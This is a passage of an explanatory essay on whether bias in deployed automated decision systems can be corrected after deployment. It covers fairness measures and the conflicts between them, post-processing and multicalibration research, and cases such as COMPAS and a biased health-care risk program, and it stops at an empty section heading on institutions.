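# Whether bias in AI systems can be fixed after deployment, and why its harms are hard to remedy

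## What bias, correction and redress mean

Algorithmic bias is a pattern in which an automated system treats some groups of people worse than others, whether by refusing them more often or by making more mistakes about them. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, employers use them to rank candidates, and governments use them to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Researchers use the term broadly, and the entry on it in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science covers both discriminatory results and results that are merely inaccurate. It traces their causes to any stage from the first framing of a problem to the daily use of the finished system.

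When bias is found in a system already in use, it raises three questions that people often treat as one: whether the organisation can correct the system, whether the system's effects end once it is corrected, and whether anyone can fully remedy the harm it has already done to people. "Correction" here means a change to a system, its outputs or its use that aims to reduce bias. "Redress" means what someone does for the people already harmed, such as reversing a decision or paying them money.

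Suppose a lender has used a model for two years to decide on small loans. An analyst traces refused applicants who later borrowed elsewhere and finds that the model refused creditworthy people from one group more often than those from another. Engineers adjust the model within a month, and the gap closes. But one creditworthy woman was refused in the model's first week and borrowed from another firm at a higher rate. Two years of those payments have left her with more debt and a worse credit file. If she applies again, the corrected model will score her on her current finances, which the old refusal helped to damage. The lender's records also still list her as a refusal, and the lender may train its next model on them. She doesn't know the refusal was a mistake because nobody has told her. Correcting the model doesn't settle whether the effects of its bias have ended or whether she will be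 compensated for her loss.

### How a score becomes a decision

A scoring model is built from past cases. For each earlier borrower, the lender has facts such as income, debts and years in the current job, which engineers call features. It also has a record of whether the borrower repaid, which is the target, the outcome it wants to predict. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. The finished model takes a new applicant's features and produces a score, such as an estimated 83% chance of repayment.

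To turn scores into decisions, the lender has to pick a threshold and approve applicants who score above it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the trade-off in moving that threshold. Lowering it approves more people who will default (false positives, if "yes" means approval), while raising it rejects more people who would have repaid (false negatives). In many organisations, a member of staff then looks at the score and makes the final decision.

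### Where bias enters

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) argues that "biased data", which people often blame for these problems, covers too many different faults to be a useful term. It gives the example of two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's because it was trained on too few pictures of women. She collects more, and the detector improves. The other has a model that seldom rates women as suitable job candidates. He also collects many more records of women, but his model does not improve, because it learns from the ratings of human assessors who marked women down, and the new records contain the same bias.

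A model can perform worse for a group when its training data contains too few examples of that group. In ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million images, about 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite tests in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse at categories such as "bridegroom" when the photographs came from Pakistan or India. A representative sample does not necessarily help, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only about 5% of the sample, which still gives the model little to learn from. Lenders have an additional difficulty, since they see repayment only among the people they approved.

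The hiring model's fault lay in its target. Organisations often want to know something that nobody has recorded, so developers use a stand-in, such as arrests in place of crime, or the painkillers a doctor prescribed in place of the pain a patient felt. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, classes this as measurement bias, which includes cases where the stand-in works less well for one group than for another.

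Past discrimination can also affect a model through accurate records. If employers have long kept a group out of well-paid work, its members will have lower incomes and may well repay loans less often. A model can learn this pattern correctly, but whether a lender should act on it is a moral question that better measurement will not answer. Deleting the protected attribute (race, sex, age or another characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment) does little to help, because a model can usually reconstruct it from other features, as Hardt and colleagues point out. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) gives a recruitment example in which years of experience reveal a candidate's age.

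The threshold itself can cause harm. Suppose one group has little credit history, so its good applicants tend to score just below the threshold, while good applicants from another group score well above it. A single threshold then rejects many more of the first group's good applicants. Errors may also harm one group more than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports Long's argument that fairness then calls for different thresholds.

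Bias can also come from the staff who use a model. Waller and colleagues describe a recruiter who adopts the model's recommendation instead of weighing it against other information, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. Staff who overrule the model can bring in bias of their own. In a study by Albright, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges with discretion over bail imposed cash bail against the score's recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Even a perfect correction to the model would leave those decisions skewed.

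### Three points of intervention

Engineers can try to reduce bias by changing the training data, the training process or the model's outputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) compares the drawbacks of each approach.

Correcting the data means changing the examples before the model learns from them, for instance by giving more weight to cases from a neglected group. The corrected data can be used to train almost any kind of model, but the changes may also remove legitimate, useful patterns, and there is seldom a guarantee of how much accuracy will be lost. Correcting the training means adding a penalty to the training objective for large gaps between groups, so that the model gives up some accuracy to narrow them. Ferrara judges that this usually gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but each method suits only certain kinds of model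 and requires retraining the model.

Post-processing corrects a trained model's outputs by adjusting its scores, rankings or thresholds without changing the model itself. It needs no retraining, so Ferrara considers it the natural choice for a system already in production, including a purchased system whose internals the user cannot access. However, the adjustment can spoil properties that the original scores had.

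In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 37.9% of the open-source projects studied corrected their training data in some way, and this was the most common approach throughout the years covered. The credit-approval projects in the sample used all three approaches. None of the three corrects the bias that arises when the recruiter adopts every verdict or the judge overrules verdicts selectively. To correct that bias, an organisation has to change how people use the system.

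### What to measure

To know whether a correction has worked, someone has to measure bias before and after it. Three measures come up again and again.

Demographic parity requires every group to receive the favourable decision at the same rate. If a lender approves 70% of men, it must approve 70% of women.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares groups among people with the same actual outcome. Among applicants who would repay a loan, the share approved must be the same in every group (an equal true positive rate). Among those who would default, the share approved must also be the same in every group (an equal false positive rate). A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only an equal true positive rate.

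Equal precision requires that the same share of the lender's approved applicants go on to repay in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this predictive parity.

Each definition of fairness answers a reasonable complaint. A creditworthy woman who was refused a loan may want to know whether creditworthy men were refused as often, which equalized odds addresses. An investor who buys the loans wants approved borrowers to be equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, suits someone who distrusts the repayment records, although Hardt and colleagues think it a poor measure. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and approving the same share of the other at random. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would also fail it whenever the groups repay at different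 rates.

### Why the measures conflict

Even a careful lender may be unable to meet all three. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, of whom 800 in group A and 500 in group B would repay. The groups' base rates are then 80% and 50%. Suppose also that the lender satisfies equalized odds exactly, by approving 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
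|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved and would repay (90%) | 720 | 450 |
| Approved and would default (20%) | 40 | 100 |
| All approvals | 760 | 550 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 94.7% | 81.8% |

The error rates are the same for both groups, but demographic parity fails because the lender approves 76% of group A and 55% of group B. Precision also differs, since an approved applicant from group B is more than three times as likely to default. The model treats both groups the same way, but group B contains more people who would default, so approving 20% of them in each group lets through 100 in group B and 40 in group A.

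To reach 94.7% precision in group B while still approving 450 people who would repay, the lender could approve only 25 of the 500 who would not. That is 5%, against 20% in group A, so equalized odds no longer holds. The lender would also need a model that better distinguishes between those who would repay and those who would not in group B. With its current model, it could only raise the threshold for group B, which would mean refusing more people who would have repaid. Demographic parity would have harsher effects. If the lender approves 760 people in group B to match group A, at least 260 of them will default, because only 500 would repay. If it instead cuts group A to 550 approvals to match group B, it turns away at least 250 people who would have repaid.

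Chouldechova showed that no choice of numbers avoids this, by way of a formula that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first bracket can differ between them. It is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, for group A and 1 for group B. Group A's false positive rate must therefore be four times group B's, as in the attempted repair, where the rates were 20% and 5%.

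She was interested in COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. "Yes" there means "high risk", so a false positive hurts the defendant. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that the label predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. In the Florida data they were arguing about, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Both sides were right about the figures, which was possible because these base rates were so far apart and the tool makes mistakes.

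Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, meaning that of the people in each group with a score of 80%, about 80% have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups. A method can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only when the data come close to one of those two situations. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to scores assigned by people as well as by computers.

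The loan example illustrates both exceptions. A perfect model would approve the 800 and 500 people who would repay, so both error rates and precision would match across the groups, though approval rates would still differ. If 800 people in each group would repay, the two columns of the table would be identical. Neither exception helps lenders much in practice, because no model predicts repayment perfectly and a lender can rarely set base rates.

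In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Raghavan surveys attempts to get around the theorem, including systems that decide only some cases and pass the rest to a human. Such a system could in principle meet every condition on a subset of cases where the base rates are equal, but the theorem still applies to the humans who decide the remaining cases. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. People respond to incentives, so an institution might equalise the groups' behaviour by changing the consequences of a decision, such as the size of a fine. In this model the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision disappears, but possibly only because the same decision now has heavier consequences for one group than for the other, which looks more like shifting the inequality than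 removing it.

Some philosophers deny that fairness requires all of these measures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden holds that it requires only calibration within groups. Green and Hu object to the framing, arguing that statistical measures can conflict without showing that fairness itself is in conflict. They may be right, but a lender who has to approve a corrected model still needs some test to judge it by.

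"Fixed" always means fixed by a stated measure. The hypothetical lender closed the gap in wrongful refusals between the two groups. If the groups repay at different rates, its loans may now default more often in one group than in the other. A critic using that measure could call the corrected model biased without making any error in calculation.

Legal tests for bias do not match the statistical ones exactly. In the United States, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact means burdening a protected group through a neutral practice without sufficient justification. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. The rule applies to everyone but excludes far more women than men. The employer would have to show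 that the work requires that height, and could still lose if a step stool would solve the problem. In employment, regulators generally look for a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Group B's approval rate, at 72% of group A's, is below that threshold.

Whether that comparison still has legal force in lending is in dispute. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, issued a rule stating that the credit discrimination statute does not recognise disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims, Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. In October, two organisations challenged the lending rule in court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

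### Three positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do with a biased system. Some think engineers can correct it after training by adjusting its outputs to meet a chosen measure, without rebuilding it. Others think organisations must prevent bias before deployment, because a later adjustment leaves the causes in place and comes too late for people the system has already refused. A third group argues that whoever harmed those people owes them redress, whatever happens to the model.

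## The case that bias can be corrected after training

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), compares two studies of racial discrimination he co-wrote. For the first, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which were randomly given distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names received 50% more calls for interview. After months of faxing résumés and waiting for replies, the study showed that employers discriminated on average, but not which employers did. Fifteen years later, Mullainathan and three colleagues examined a computer program that selects patients for extra medical care, and found that it underrated how ill Black patients were. This time they did not need to invent anything, because they could compare the program's scores with the patients' records.

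He argues that researchers can inspect a model in ways they can't inspect a manager. People explain their decisions after the fact, and their explanations shift, but a researcher can run hundreds of thousands of cases through a model and map where the results differ by race. A model is also easier to repair. Training courses against unconscious bias have had a modest effect at best, whereas engineers can update software. By the time he wrote, both his team and the program's manufacturer had built prototypes of a corrected version. He compares the task to fixing a camera that doesn't register dark skin, which is much easier than fixing a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

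Mullainathan's argument that bias can be corrected depends on organisations storing the data they used to build and test their models, and on a well-funded regulator having trained auditors to examine it. People who quote his title tend to leave out this condition, which the United States did not meet in 2019. He also does not think that better algorithms will remove the deeper inequalities in American society.

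### Adjusting the verdicts

The easiest correction is post-processing, which adjusts only a model's outputs. Hardt and colleagues showed how to reach equalized odds this way. To work out the adjustment, an engineer needs each past applicant's model output, group and true outcome, but not their income or job history. Applying it to new applicants requires only the output and the group.

When a lending model outputs only yes (approve) or no (refuse), the lender can follow its decisions, reverse them, approve everyone or refuse everyone in each group. Each policy has a false positive rate and a true positive rate for that group, which can be plotted as a point on a graph. If the lender picks a policy at random for each applicant, it can reach any point inside the four-sided figure with those points as its corners, and no point outside it. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same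 point. The lender therefore looks at the area where the two groups' figures overlap and picks the point at which its mistakes cost least. Standard optimisation software can find that point almost instantly.

Suppose the model approves 90% of creditworthy applicants from group A but only 70% from group B (the true positive rates), and 20% of applicants who are not creditworthy from each group (the false positive rate). Using the model's verdicts alone, the lender cannot raise B's true positive rate to 90% and keep its false positive rate at 20%. Approving two-thirds of B's refused applicants at random would raise the true positive rate to 90%, but it would also raise the false positive rate to 73%. Unless the lender would do better to approve everyone or refuse everyone, the best rates that both groups can share are B's current ones, so the lender has to lower A's true positive rate to 70%.

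To do that, it follows the model for a share *w* of A's applicants, approves a share *a* whatever the verdict, and refuses the rest. The false positive rate must come out at 20% and the true positive rate at 70%:

0.2*w* + *a* = 0.2

0.9*w* + *a* = 0.7

Subtracting one line from the other gives 0.7*w* = 0.5. So the lender follows the model for 71.4% of A's applicants, approves 5.7% regardless, and refuses the remaining 22.9%, however good their finances. The results below assume 1,000 applicants from each group, of whom 800 in A and 500 in B would repay.

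| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 560 | 350 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 240 | 150 |
| Would default, approved | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Would default, refused | 160 | 160 | 400 |

The gap has closed, but no one in group B has gained a loan. Group A has 160 fewer good loans, and the lender has lost the income from them. Critics call this levelling down. Hardt and colleagues argue that the method shifts the burden of the model's poor predictions about B from creditworthy people in that group to the lender, which can collect better information about B and regain its profit. That is a fair point about incentives, though the 160 creditworthy people in A who lose loans also bear the burden.

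### What a score allows

Most lenders have a score for each applicant, not just a yes-or-no decision, which gives them many more ways to correct bias. They can set a separate threshold for each group, though this may not be legal. If they aim only for equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants, one fixed threshold per group is enough and no decision has to be random. Lowering group B's threshold then lets in creditworthy applicants whom the model had scored slightly too low. Equalized odds is harder to reach because the false positive rates must match too. It usually needs two thresholds per group, with a random draw for applicants who score between them.

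Hardt and colleagues tried both on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using race as the protected attribute. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over roughly the next two years. They imagined a lender that profits from approving people at a given score if at least 82% of them don't default, and calculated how much of the maximum profit it would keep under each rule.

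| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one threshold for everyone, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people, among those who would not have defaulted. Equal opportunity closed that gap at a cost of about 7% of the maximum profit. Equalized odds cost more than twice as much, because the lender had to predict no more accurately for any group than for the one it predicted worst. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for creditworthy people in every group, so the levelling down in the worked example was not just a result of the numbers chosen for it.

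A theorem also supports adjusting outputs. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score is close to the best prediction possible from the available features, the adjusted version will be close to the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds using those same features. Rebuilding the model with fairness in mind would then gain almost nothing. But if the features contain little information about group B, the adjusted model will be poor too. They recommend their method only when an organisation can no longer invest in better features and more data.

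"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" also acknowledges that its correction method cannot always detect how a lender arrived at its scores. The paper describes two imaginary lenders. One uses the applicant's group, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, to sharpen its predictions. The other uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and directly determines who repays. Most people would judge these lenders differently, yet the scores, groups and outcomes can follow exactly the same statistical pattern in both cases. An engineer who has only this information would make the same adjustment to both.

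### Seven years of rivals

After 2016, researchers published hundreds of papers proposing methods meant to improve on this simple adjustment, usually by changing the training data or the training process. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested whether the newer methods were better. Hardt had a stake in the result because the simple adjustment was his own invention, but he and Cruz released their code and their results for every model.

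Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons between new training methods and adjustments made after training were flawed in two ways. First, they compared methods that had different gaps between the groups' error rates. For example, a new training method might produce a model with 80% accuracy and a gap of five percentage points, while the adjusted older model has 79% accuracy and no gap. The new method looks better, but high accuracy is easier to reach when a gap is allowed. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a version of the adjustment that can stop at any chosen gap, so that they could compare methods at the same level. Second, the new method may have started from a stronger model. Its extra accuracy would then come from better predictions in general rather than from how it handled fairness.

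"Unprocessing" deals with the unequal starting points. Cruz and Hardt take a model trained to be fair and choose new thresholds for each group to make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This shows how good its underlying scores are. They do the same to every model in the comparison, pick the one with the most accurate scores, and then adjust that model to each level of fairness. If the newer methods have a real advantage, some of their models should still beat it.

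Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on 6 datasets and found that adjusting the decision thresholds of the most accurate model after training matched or beat every other method, within the margin of statistical error, in all 11 evaluation scenarios. Five of the datasets came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. They used each of these in two scenarios, one with four racial groups and one with two. The eleventh scenario used a survey of medical spending. For each scenario they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of ordinary and fairness-aware methods with 50 different settings each. One of the strongest rival methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model, while calculating the new thresholds usually took a few seconds.

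The result is strong within the limits Cruz and Hardt acknowledge. They used only tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, not images or text. They looked only at error rates and took no position on whether anyone should equalise them. The medical dataset was small, with wide margins of error. Woodworth and colleagues had already constructed artificial cases in which adjusting outputs is not the best approach.

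Cruz and Hardt's results also give some reason not to skip fairness-aware training. In three of the five census tasks with four racial groups, the most accurate underlying scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to those methods having found better predictions, which the adjustment could then use. They also chose the best of 1,000 models each time, whereas an organisation with a biased system in use has only one model, which may be mediocre. Their experiments show that adjusting an excellent model is hard to beat, but not that adjusting a mediocre one is as good as replacing it.

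A later comparison, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), is slightly less favourable to adjusting outputs. It reports that methods which change the training process can reach higher accuracy, but in most cases could not make the gaps between groups as small, especially when there were more than two possible answers. The paper's explanation is that adjusting outputs is an easy mathematical problem with an exact solution, whereas training under a fairness constraint is hard to do well. A lender that wants the smallest possible gap would still adjust outputs, but one willing to accept some gap in exchange for accuracy might not.

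### Corrections for many groups at once

Setting a separate threshold for each group works when someone has listed the groups. But a lender that equalises approval rates by race and then by sex may still refuse too many Black women. If it adds age and disability, the groups soon become too numerous and too small to adjust one by one. Computer scientists have developed two corrections for this problem, called multiaccuracy and multicalibration.

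Multiaccuracy requires that a model's predictions be neither too high nor too low on average in any group that a simple rule can pick out from the data. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) describes how to achieve this without access to the model's internals. Engineers collect a fairly small set of cases with known outcomes, run the model on them, and train a second, simpler model, called the auditor, to predict the first model's errors. If the auditor succeeds, the errors have a pattern, and the engineers shift the predictions to cancel it. They repeat this until the auditor can't predict the errors above a set tolerance.

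Kim and two colleagues tested the method on a model that classified faces as male or female. They had trained it on more than 200,000 photographs, and it was right 98.4% of the time on other pictures from the same collection. On a second set of photographs, balanced by sex and skin colour, it misclassified 39.8% of dark-skinned women and none of the light-skinned men. They corrected the model using 855 photographs, without telling the auditor anyone's race or sex. In the first round the auditor's strongest signals came from women of all skin colours, and in the second from dark-skinned women. After five rounds the error rate for dark-skinned women had fallen to 12.5%, and the overall error rate had fallen from 9.9% to 3.9%.

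This is a large improvement, but the test set held only 415 faces, about 90 of them dark-skinned women. Retraining the last two layers of the network on the same 855 photographs did better, with an error rate of 6.8% for dark-skinned women. The correction from outside did better only when the researchers had fewer photographs. In a separate test on a less balanced set of photographs, the correction halved the error rate for women but raised the rate for men from 0.7% to 3.2%. Kim and colleagues prove what they call a "do no harm" guarantee, but it allows a group's error rate to triple, plus a small margin. They regard this limit as very pessimistic.

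Multicalibration is a stricter requirement. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) points out that a lender's scores can be calibrated for a group as a whole while the lender still treats people in it badly. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in a poor neighbourhood would repay a mortgage. If the lender scores everyone there at 40%, its scores are perfectly calibrated for the neighbourhood, and it can refuse them all. Now suppose 300 of them have held the same job for five years, and 240 of those would repay. Multicalibration requires the scores to be right for that smaller group as well, because a simple rule can identify it. The 300 must get scores averaging 80%, and the other 700, of whom 160 would repay, drop to an average of about 23%. The correction separates people whom the lender had lumped together, but the neighbourhood's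 average score stays at 40%.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that engineers can correct any existing model in this way without making its predictions less accurate, as measured by average squared error. The method avoids the trade-off in the credit-score experiment, where every step towards equal error rates cost the lender money, because it doesn't aim for equal error rates. The researchers doubt that unequal error rates are always a sign of discrimination. In their example, a forecaster predicts, a year ahead, an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were excellent, yet the mayor of the rainy city could complain that its sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain, while the other city's were given only 20%. Nobody could have known in advance which days would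 be sunny. A supporter of equalized odds might reply that refusing a creditworthy person a loan is much worse than a gloomy forecast.

Later methods make these corrections with little enough computation for routine use. In *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022), a lightweight adjustment quickly brought an off-the-shelf model close to the chosen fairness constraints for overlapping groups defined by race and sex in Pennsylvania census data. Sometimes a model needs little correction. In the experiments in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), ordinary training could already produce low multicalibration error on tabular data, although a later adjustment generally reduced the error further.

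Even so, companies had been slow to adopt the idea. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, blame methods that required engineers to define every group by hand, ran too slowly on large datasets, and could make predictions worse. Their own version needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and searches for the groups itself. It trains a series of small decision trees on those features and the model's current predictions, corrects the predictions, and repeats. It stops when another round no longer improves predictions on data it has set aside. If even the first round makes them worse, it leaves the model unchanged. Meta, where most of the team works, uses it on hundreds of deployed models, but the tests the company reports measure predictive performance rather than how people in different groups fared.

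### When the target is wrong

All these corrections rely on the recorded outcome. Equalized odds compares people who did repay, and multicalibration matches scores to how often people repaid. If the record is a poor measure of what matters, the adjusted model will reproduce the fault. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set that problem aside and deal only with bias that arises while a model learns from its data.

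The health program that Mullainathan helped to examine had this fault. American health systems use programs like it to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such programs to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that this widely used program gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared the scores with the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. A score in the top 3% automatically qualified a patient there for the extra help, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

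At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

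The program did not use race. Its designers had set it to predict next year's medical costs, reasonably assuming that sick people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, doctors' treatment of Black patients, and those patients' distrust of doctors. The score was reasonably fair as a forecast of costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked whether the score was calibrated to costs would have approved the program.

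The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. That share was 21.0% when the model predicted avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The change made little difference to how well the models identified illness or avoidable costs, but the chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Patients in its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

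Doctors could use what they knew about their patients when deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health, the figure would have been 29.2%. The doctors' judgement made little difference to the result, which fits Mullainathan's view that software is easier to change than people.

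When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the program's data and training process but replaced the target with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

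This is the optimists' best example of correcting a system after deployment, but it does not support correcting outputs alone, because the two teams had to train a new model. With good illness records, a hospital could have kept the old scores and set a lower cut-off for Black patients. That would have admitted more of them, but the program would still have ranked patients within each race by expected cost, so a very ill white patient who rarely saw a doctor would have stayed near the bottom, whereas the new target changes the order for everyone. When Obermeyer and colleagues published, the new model was still an experiment, and they and the manufacturer hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the program.

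## The case that bias must be prevented before deployment

The health program improved only when researchers and its manufacturer trained a new model to predict something else. People who favour prevention think this case is typical. Before a system goes into use, its designers decide what it predicts, what information it keeps and what the organisation will do with the result. Adjusting the outputs later does not change any of those decisions.

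### Information lost in training

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed a case in which adjusting a model's outputs leaves it no more accurate than a coin toss. Nathan Srebro, a co-author, had helped invent the adjustment.

A lender with 1,000 applicants, half of whom would repay, illustrates their case. An applicant's group correctly predicts whether they would repay 90% of the time, so group A contains 450 people who would repay and 50 who would default, and group B contains the reverse. The lender also knows one legitimate fact about each applicant, such as whether they have a steady job, which predicts repayment correctly 80% of the time in both groups.

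If the lender trains a yes-or-no model for accuracy alone, the model will use only group membership. Of the 130 people in group A without a steady job, 90 would repay and 40 would default, so approving them all is right more often than refusing them all. In group B, most people with a steady job would default, so refusing them all is right more often. The model therefore approves everyone in A and refuses everyone in B, whether or not they have a steady job, and makes 100 mistakes.

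An engineer now has to correct this model to satisfy equalized odds. Everyone in A has the same verdict and so does everyone in B, so the engineer can't use the verdicts to tell good applicants from bad ones within a group. The engineer can only approve the same share of each group at random, and half the decisions will be wrong whatever that share is. A model that used only jobs would have satisfied equalized odds with far fewer mistakes.

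| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Mistakes | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group alone | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 100 | No |
| Group alone, then corrected | Any share, at random | The same share | 500 | Yes |
| Steady job alone | 370 of 500 | 130 of 500 | 200 | Yes |

If training discards information, nobody can recover it from the outputs. But the correction fails here because the model gives only a yes or a no. A good model that produced scores would put the chance of repayment in A at 97% for people with a steady job and 69% for those without. In B, the figures would be 31% and 3%. The correction would then work, because a threshold of 80% for A and 20% for B would approve exactly the people with steady jobs.

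Woodworth and colleagues accept that adjusting a near-perfect score works, but they doubt that organisations can learn such a score from limited data. They also show that the failure returns if the model is too simple, such as one limited to a single feature. They conclude that designers have to build fairness into the training. But they also prove that finding the best fair yes-or-no model is computationally intractable in general. Their own method still ends with a correction after training, because training on a sample only brings the error rates close to equal.

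The proof uses a constructed example, and Cruz and Hardt report that such cases did not arise in the real tabular data they tested, probably because modern methods produce good scores on that kind of data. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), which develops its own output correction, says it is unclear how likely the problem is in practice. The proof is a serious warning for an organisation that has only verdicts to work with, perhaps because a vendor supplies nothing else, but it is a much weaker reason for a lender with a good score to avoid correcting outputs.

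### Errors against a biased record

The argument from measurement is harder to answer: if the recorded outcome is itself biased, equal error rates preserve the bias.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have worked for a company, and 500 of each were good at the job. Their assessors rated the men accurately but marked 200 of the good women as poor, so the record shows 500 good men and 300 good women. A model that reproduced this record perfectly would have an error rate of zero for both men and women when judged against it, so it would satisfy equalized odds. An auditor using the company's records would find no errors, even though the model would reject 40% of the good women and none of the good men.

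Arrest records have the same fault. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will arrest more of its residents for the same conduct. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute relied on recorded reoffending, because nobody had a record of the offences the police missed. The health program had the same problem, because it used cost in place of illness.

A company that distrusts its records could use demographic parity, which ignores them, and select as many women as men. It would then have to find 200 more women among the 700 whom the assessors marked as poor. If it picked at random, about 57 of the 200 would be good at the job. Parity corrects the number of women selected, but the company still can't tell which women the assessors misjudged.

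Some kinds of biased data are easier to deal with. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately add bias to data and test how well fairness methods work. In one setting, the classifier with the fewest errors on the test data was also the closest to equalized odds, so there was no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Adjusting the outputs gave results similar to changing the training. But the researchers knew what kind of bias they had added, while a company using 20 years of staff assessments doesn't know what kind of bias they contain.

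The measurement argument rules out corrections that leave the target unchanged. A correction can still come after deployment, since the health program's manufacturer and the researchers replaced the target years after hospitals had begun using the program. But the argument does support examining the record closely before anyone relies on it. Rotterdam used a model to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations until 2023, when journalists reported that it was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, among others. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the city could have identified such biases beforehand by examining the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. Rotterdam had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

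### Fairness as a property of institutions

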